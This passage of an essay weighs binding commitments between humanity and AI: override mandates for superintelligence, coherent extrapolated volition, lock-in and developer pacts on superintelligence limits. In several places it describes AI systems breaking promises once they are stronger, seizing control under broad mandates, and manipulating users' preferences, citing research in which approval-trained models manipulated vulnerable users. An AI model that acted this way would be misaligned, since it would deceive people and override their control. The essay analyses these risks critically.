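The same reasoning might apply to a deal between people and AI systems. A system that is unsure whether people will stay in control could promise to respect their choices if it becomes stronger, in return for good treatment if it doesn't. That would give it a reason to make the promise, but not to keep it once it became stronger. A commenter on Forethought's article makes a similar point about human deals, which stronger parties have often broken.

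Forethought suggests that AI could monitor and enforce some agreements, and act as an arbiter that both sides trust. But an arbiter could not enforce its rulings against a stronger system, and if it were the stronger one, it could break the promise itself. Several systems of similar strength might restrain one another, though they could also make a deal at people's expense.

Law and arbitration therefore both depend on the values of the AI systems that enforce them. If nobody can verify those values, a foreclosure guarantee is safer. Patell and Guest use this term for an action that makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible. Here, it could mean not building any system, or group of systems, able to overrule everyone. People would then keep their power and have much less need for the promise.

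### The price of a permanent guarantee

If people found a way to make the guarantee hold, those living under it might be unable to change it later, a situation known as lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could make commitments effectively permanent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human decision-making struggles to keep up. At that pace, the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They also think some agreements, such as those on sharing power, are feasible only if people work on them before this acceleration begins. People may therefore have to write the guarantee before they understand the world it will apply to.

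A mistake in an irrebuttable presumption would be very hard to correct. AI systems that enforced it perfectly would not be allowed to put back the drip that Jonas pulls out in his delirium. If someone later invented a drug that left people lucid but unable to refuse any offer, the systems would still have to honour every contract those people signed. Kolt warns that perfect enforcement could obstruct reform, since people who challenge a law might face punishment before they could make their case. Even if everyone alive wanted an exception, they could not create one, although the rule would treat them as competent to make every other decision about their lives.

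A presumption that people can amend avoids this problem but is easier to lose. If there is a 1% chance each year that panic, a powerful faction or a persuasive AI system leads them to repeal it, the presumption has about an even chance of surviving 69 years. A repeal would matter less if people could reverse it, so the greatest danger is one that also takes away their power to restore the presumption.

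The best version of this presumption would probably let people change everything except their power to make further changes. They could create exceptions, such as one for delirious patients, but each would expire after a fixed period unless they renewed it. Jefferson's proposed 19-year limit might suit these exceptions better than it suited whole constitutions. Madison feared that an expired constitution would leave a country with no government, but an expired exception would only restore people's authority over their own lives. The clause protecting the power to amend should also protect itself from amendment, which Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law does not clearly do.

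Rost adds that people must be able to use any power of override with the abilities they already have. They could vote on paper and count the ballots by hand, so that no machine would need to certify the result. But AI systems would still have to obey the result. A system that accepted only the amendments it considered wise would again be overruling people because it trusted its own judgement more than theirs.

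## Could humanity authorise superintelligent systems to override it?

People could also make the opposite commitment and order AI systems to overrule them in an emergency. Suppose every government signs a treaty under which superintelligent systems must block any order to launch nuclear weapons, whatever anyone says at the time. Humanity would be Ulysses, the systems would be the crew, and the Sirens' song would be whatever makes a war seem necessary. A broader treaty might require the systems to stop anything its signatories would have wanted stopped.

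### The case for a mandate

An AI system that people can correct should normally accept their new instructions. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) argues that it should refuse when the person giving the instructions is "predictably captured" by the situation, as Odysseus knew he would be by the Sirens' song. In Chang's view, refusing then protects the person's agency, because it preserves the conditions under which they can make a legitimate change.

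Nuclear war fits this description well. A leader who believes missiles are coming may have less than half an hour to respond, with poor information and frightened advisers. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If asked in calm times, few people would want their survival to depend on such a guess.

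The harm a mistaken launch could do is another reason for binding. By the earlier rule, the greater that harm, the less likely a mistake has to be for binding to be worthwhile. If a mistaken launch does 1,000 units of harm and a justified one does 1 unit of good, binding is worthwhile once the chance that a launch order is mistaken exceeds about 0.1%. Humanity should then bind itself even if it expects almost every launch order to be justified.

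But the rule assumes that the enforcer does only what the contract specifies. A system that can stop every government from launching its missiles can probably stop governments from doing many other things. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and the system would prevent 80% of such wars, which removes 0.4 percentage points of risk. If giving it this power creates more than a 0.4% yearly chance of something equally bad, such as a permanent seizure of control, the mandate makes people less safe. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an outcome with any confidence.

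The mandate would also have to cover every nuclear power at once. If it blocked only one country's weapons, that country's enemies could attack without fearing retaliation.

### Could it have the same safeguards as Ruth's directive?

Ruth's directive had a trigger, outside assessors, a limited scope, a time limit and a review. A treaty could include versions of all these.

| Safeguard | A version for humanity | Main difficulty |
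|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An order to launch nuclear weapons | A new kind of weapon would not meet it |
| Independent assessor | A panel of citizens, or a separate AI system | The panel may be too slow, and the systems may share the same faults |
| Limited scope | Block the launch and do nothing else | Blocking it may require control of military communications |
| Time limit | 72 hours for each order | The system could block every new order too |
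| Review | A public inquiry afterwards | The inquiry may depend on the system's own records |
| End | The mandate lapses after ten years unless people renew it | The system has to give the power back |

The trigger works best when it is an event that anyone can check. But a mandate that narrow hardly needs a superintelligent system, since mechanical locks and rules requiring two people to act together already restrict launches. Superintelligence would be more useful for the broad mandate, which requires recognising dangers that its drafters never imagined. People would then have to accept the system's judgement that the trigger had occurred.

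It is also unclear whether the mandate should apply only when people lack capacity. That might work for a single leader, since the American constitution already lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. But stopping one leader from starting a war that nearly everyone else opposes protects most people from a few, much as ordinary law does, rather than overriding humanity.

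A real override would stop something that most people want after thinking about it. Suppose 80% of the world votes to alter all future children so that they never feel anger. The people who signed the mandate might have been appalled, but that does not show that the voters have lost decision-making capacity, because they may instead have learned something since the mandate was signed.

### No earlier episodes and perhaps no recovery

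Ruth chose her warning signs after two manic episodes. Humanity has had near misses, but two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, and no AI system has ever overruled a government to prevent one. Simulated crises could provide only some of the missing experience. If a system handled 300 of them without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, even if it behaved exactly the same way in a real crisis.

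Ruth could also say afterwards whether her psychiatrist had done the right thing. If an AI system blocks a launch, nobody sees the war that would have followed, and the leader it overruled can say she was bluffing. If it fails to act, there may be nobody left to complain. If it never gives up its power, people can complain but may be unable to change anything. Hallich holds that compulsion is right only if the person later consents, but that test would often give no answer here.

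The people who hold Ruth on the ward are separate from the judge who reviews her admission. A superintelligent system, by contrast, might read the satellite data, conclude that a launch was coming and prevent it within a minute. A panel of citizens would be a weak check if it saw only the data the system selected. It would also be living through the same crisis as everyone else. Wax protected Ulysses' crew from the Sirens' song, but it is hard to shield a panel from the panic of a war while keeping it informed.

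Even if 95% of the world's adults approved the mandate, it would bind nearly 300 million who had not, along with everyone born later. Supporters can answer that nobody can opt out of a nuclear war either, so going without a mandate also imposes a risk on people who never accepted it. This is a good answer for the narrow mandate, but a much weaker one for a mandate that could forbid a way of life, because a society can often let dissenters live differently.

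### What people would want if they knew more

A broad mandate needs a standard for deciding what to stop. If that standard were the literal wishes of the people who signed the mandate, it would preserve their mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they could have bound their descendants, they might have asked the enforcer to prevent it.

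Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, wanted a powerful AI system to act on people's "volition" instead of their current decisions. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

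Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these wishes largely agreed, and leave options open where they diverged.

Yudkowsky also describes how far the AI should trust its own extrapolation. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person, "spread" measures how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" measures how far it contradicts itself. All three weaken the case for acting, but they do so much faster when the AI would steer people towards something than when it would stop them. So improved future selves could say "Wait! Stop!" with less agreement than the AI would need to pursue a particular goal.

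This fits the override mandate, which requires only a veto. But the system can steer people if it uses its veto often enough. If a committee can choose among ten policies and the system blocks nine, the system has in effect chosen the tenth.

The essay is much more cautious about how people should treat each other. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks that settles the matter, because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. He argues that different precautions apply to an AI, partly because it could grant a wish that would end up killing the person who made it. That risk would justify an AI's refusal to help, but stopping people from acting by themselves needs a further argument.

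Minorities could also fare badly. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of people had selfish extrapolated wishes, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the first version because he thinks programmers who did so would be taking over the world. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who might look at the predicted outcome and could switch the system off but not adjust it. The Last Judge would face the same problem as the Americans of 1800, because even a good future might look horrifying.

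He meant the arrangement to last only until people had matured enough to vote directly. That resembles untying Ulysses once the ship has passed the island. But the sailors could see when they had passed it, whereas the AI would have to estimate when people had become wise enough to overrule it.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the proposal's main problems are that it would be extremely hard to build and that people's values may not converge. Yudkowsky considered his essay on it obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Even a well-engineered version would lack the kind of authorisation Ruth gave when she signed her directive, because the AI would be acting on a prediction of what an improved humanity would decide. Such a prediction has a weaker claim to authority than a decision people actually made.

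### Predicting what one patient would choose

Doctors face a small version of this problem when a patient lacks capacity and has left no instructions, and they usually ask the family. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies that asked patients what they would want in various situations and had their relatives or other chosen surrogates guess the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

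Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical tool that would estimate a patient's choice from the preferences of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict her individual choice. They reported no accuracy results from a working tool.

An accuracy figure alone would not show that such a tool could tell what an individual patient wants. If 68 patients in 100 would refuse a treatment, a rule that predicts refusal for everybody is also 68% accurate, but it is wrong about every patient who wants the treatment. A useful predictor would have to be accurate for those 32 people too. Even then, it would be safer to give its predictions to the family and doctors as evidence than to let it decide.

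Researchers can at least check these tools by comparing their predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity, but no one can run that check for an extrapolated humanity because the people they would need to ask do not exist.

### When the system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a small Ulysses contract. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Besides refusing or complying, an assistant that aims to maximise her eventual satisfaction could soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food.

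One model lets a person's way of evaluating events change over time, partly because of what the AI does. For example, suppose an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he scores the next two +100 each. The total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. An AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him.

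Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts and find problems with all of them. Several of the eight closely match positions in the dispute over advance decisions.

| Whose evaluation counts? | Similar position on advance decisions | What can go wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Dresser on Margo | The AI makes people easier to please |
| The person's at the start | Dworkin on Margo | The AI holds people to values they have outgrown |
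| The person's at the end | Hallich on later consent | The AI can do anything that leaves people approving |
| An ideal version of the person | Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Someone has to choose the ideal |
| Every version the person might become | None; each version has a veto | Often the AI may do nothing |

Their other three proposals are to use the preferences people would have developed without the AI, to forbid the AI to affect preferences at all, and to make it consider only immediate results. The first would not have the AI help people improve on the values they would otherwise have reached. The second may leave the AI little to do, and the third still permits manipulation that works immediately, such as clickbait.

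An override mandate depends most on the preferences people start with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, and he later recovers, an AI that follows his initial wishes will turn him back into one. Similarly, if people wrote a broad mandate in the months after a terrible attack, the system might keep enforcing what they had wanted out of fear after the fear had passed.

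Giving every possible version of a person a veto would prevent the intervention that the mandate was for, although it looks safer. The AI could act only if every version would find the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. A leader in a crisis may come to want revenge above all, and that version of her would object to the AI blocking her missiles. The AI could then block them only if someone had first decided that vengeful preferences did not count.

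Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate those who were easily influenced. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models behaved normally with the rest, so an average measure of their behaviour could easily have missed the manipulation.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers cannot avoid influencing people's preferences and should govern how AI systems do so. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, and have their approval on reflection, with limits on manipulation. They point out that choosing something can make people value it more, and that the wording of a question can alter the preference it is meant to measure.

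Reflective approval is a better target than whatever people currently want, but somebody still has to judge whether an approval is reflective. After a decade of taking advice from AI systems, people might approve of an override because the systems had persuaded them to. The best evidence against this would be a record of what people wanted, and why, before they relied on that advice. Ruth's directive served the same purpose by recording her values before treatment. But such a record could also tie people to views they have since had good reason to abandon.

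### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic takes a position close to the opposite of an override mandate in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes the values and priorities the company wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows, but that granting them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power would be a much larger step. It urges extreme caution about such decisions and wants to avoid making them now wherever possible.

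Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. The constitution's absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own conduct. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the prohibition does not require it to do whatever is necessary to prevent one. Similarly, Claude could refuse to help plan a nuclear strike without having the authority to block it.

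This fails to prevent some disasters, but it avoids giving a system an open-ended reason to seize control. An AI ordered to prevent every nuclear war might decide it had to watch every government, then disarm them, then make sure nobody could rearm.

Anthropic also expects parts of the constitution to look misguided later and plans to revise it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* objects that Anthropic does not explain who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) similarly argue that the language of constitutions and virtue may obscure who holds the power to shape an AI's behaviour. If a later version authorised Claude to override people, a company would have entered into a Ulysses contract on humanity's behalf.

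### Binding the developers instead

People can also use a Ulysses pact to stop themselves from building systems they could not control. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on evolving limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They argue that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

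Their reason also counts against the override mandate. Even if the mandate's supporters gave the enforcer good values, they could still be unable to correct it if it misunderstood its instructions.

A pact needs a trigger that developers can measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements even though they help competitors judge its progress.

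Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also released Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that people must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but thinks that as the basis for a limit it has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It does not capture the later stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

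There is some evidence that a cap on perplexity could slow AI progress but not stop it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the frontier normally gained 10 points a year, models under a cap would still gain about 5. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models, which might improve faster by other means if a cap left them no alternative. The pact would therefore need other triggers as well.

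Such a pact would also need someone other than the developers to enforce it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if outside assessors decide. A company about to lose its lead would be tempted to break its commitment, much as Ulysses was near the Sirens. And if five companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to the pact in a given year, the chance that all five did so would be only 59%.

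Still, a pact of this kind has advantages over an override mandate. People enforce it on other people, they can amend it when they learn more, and a mistake would mostly delay them. It does nothing about nuclear war, but governments could also bind themselves there, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles so that a launch takes days. Stored warheads are easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so rivals would have to do this together and let each other inspect the stores. The delay would provide most of the benefit of a 72-hour block by an AI system, and nobody would have to rely on the system to lift the block.
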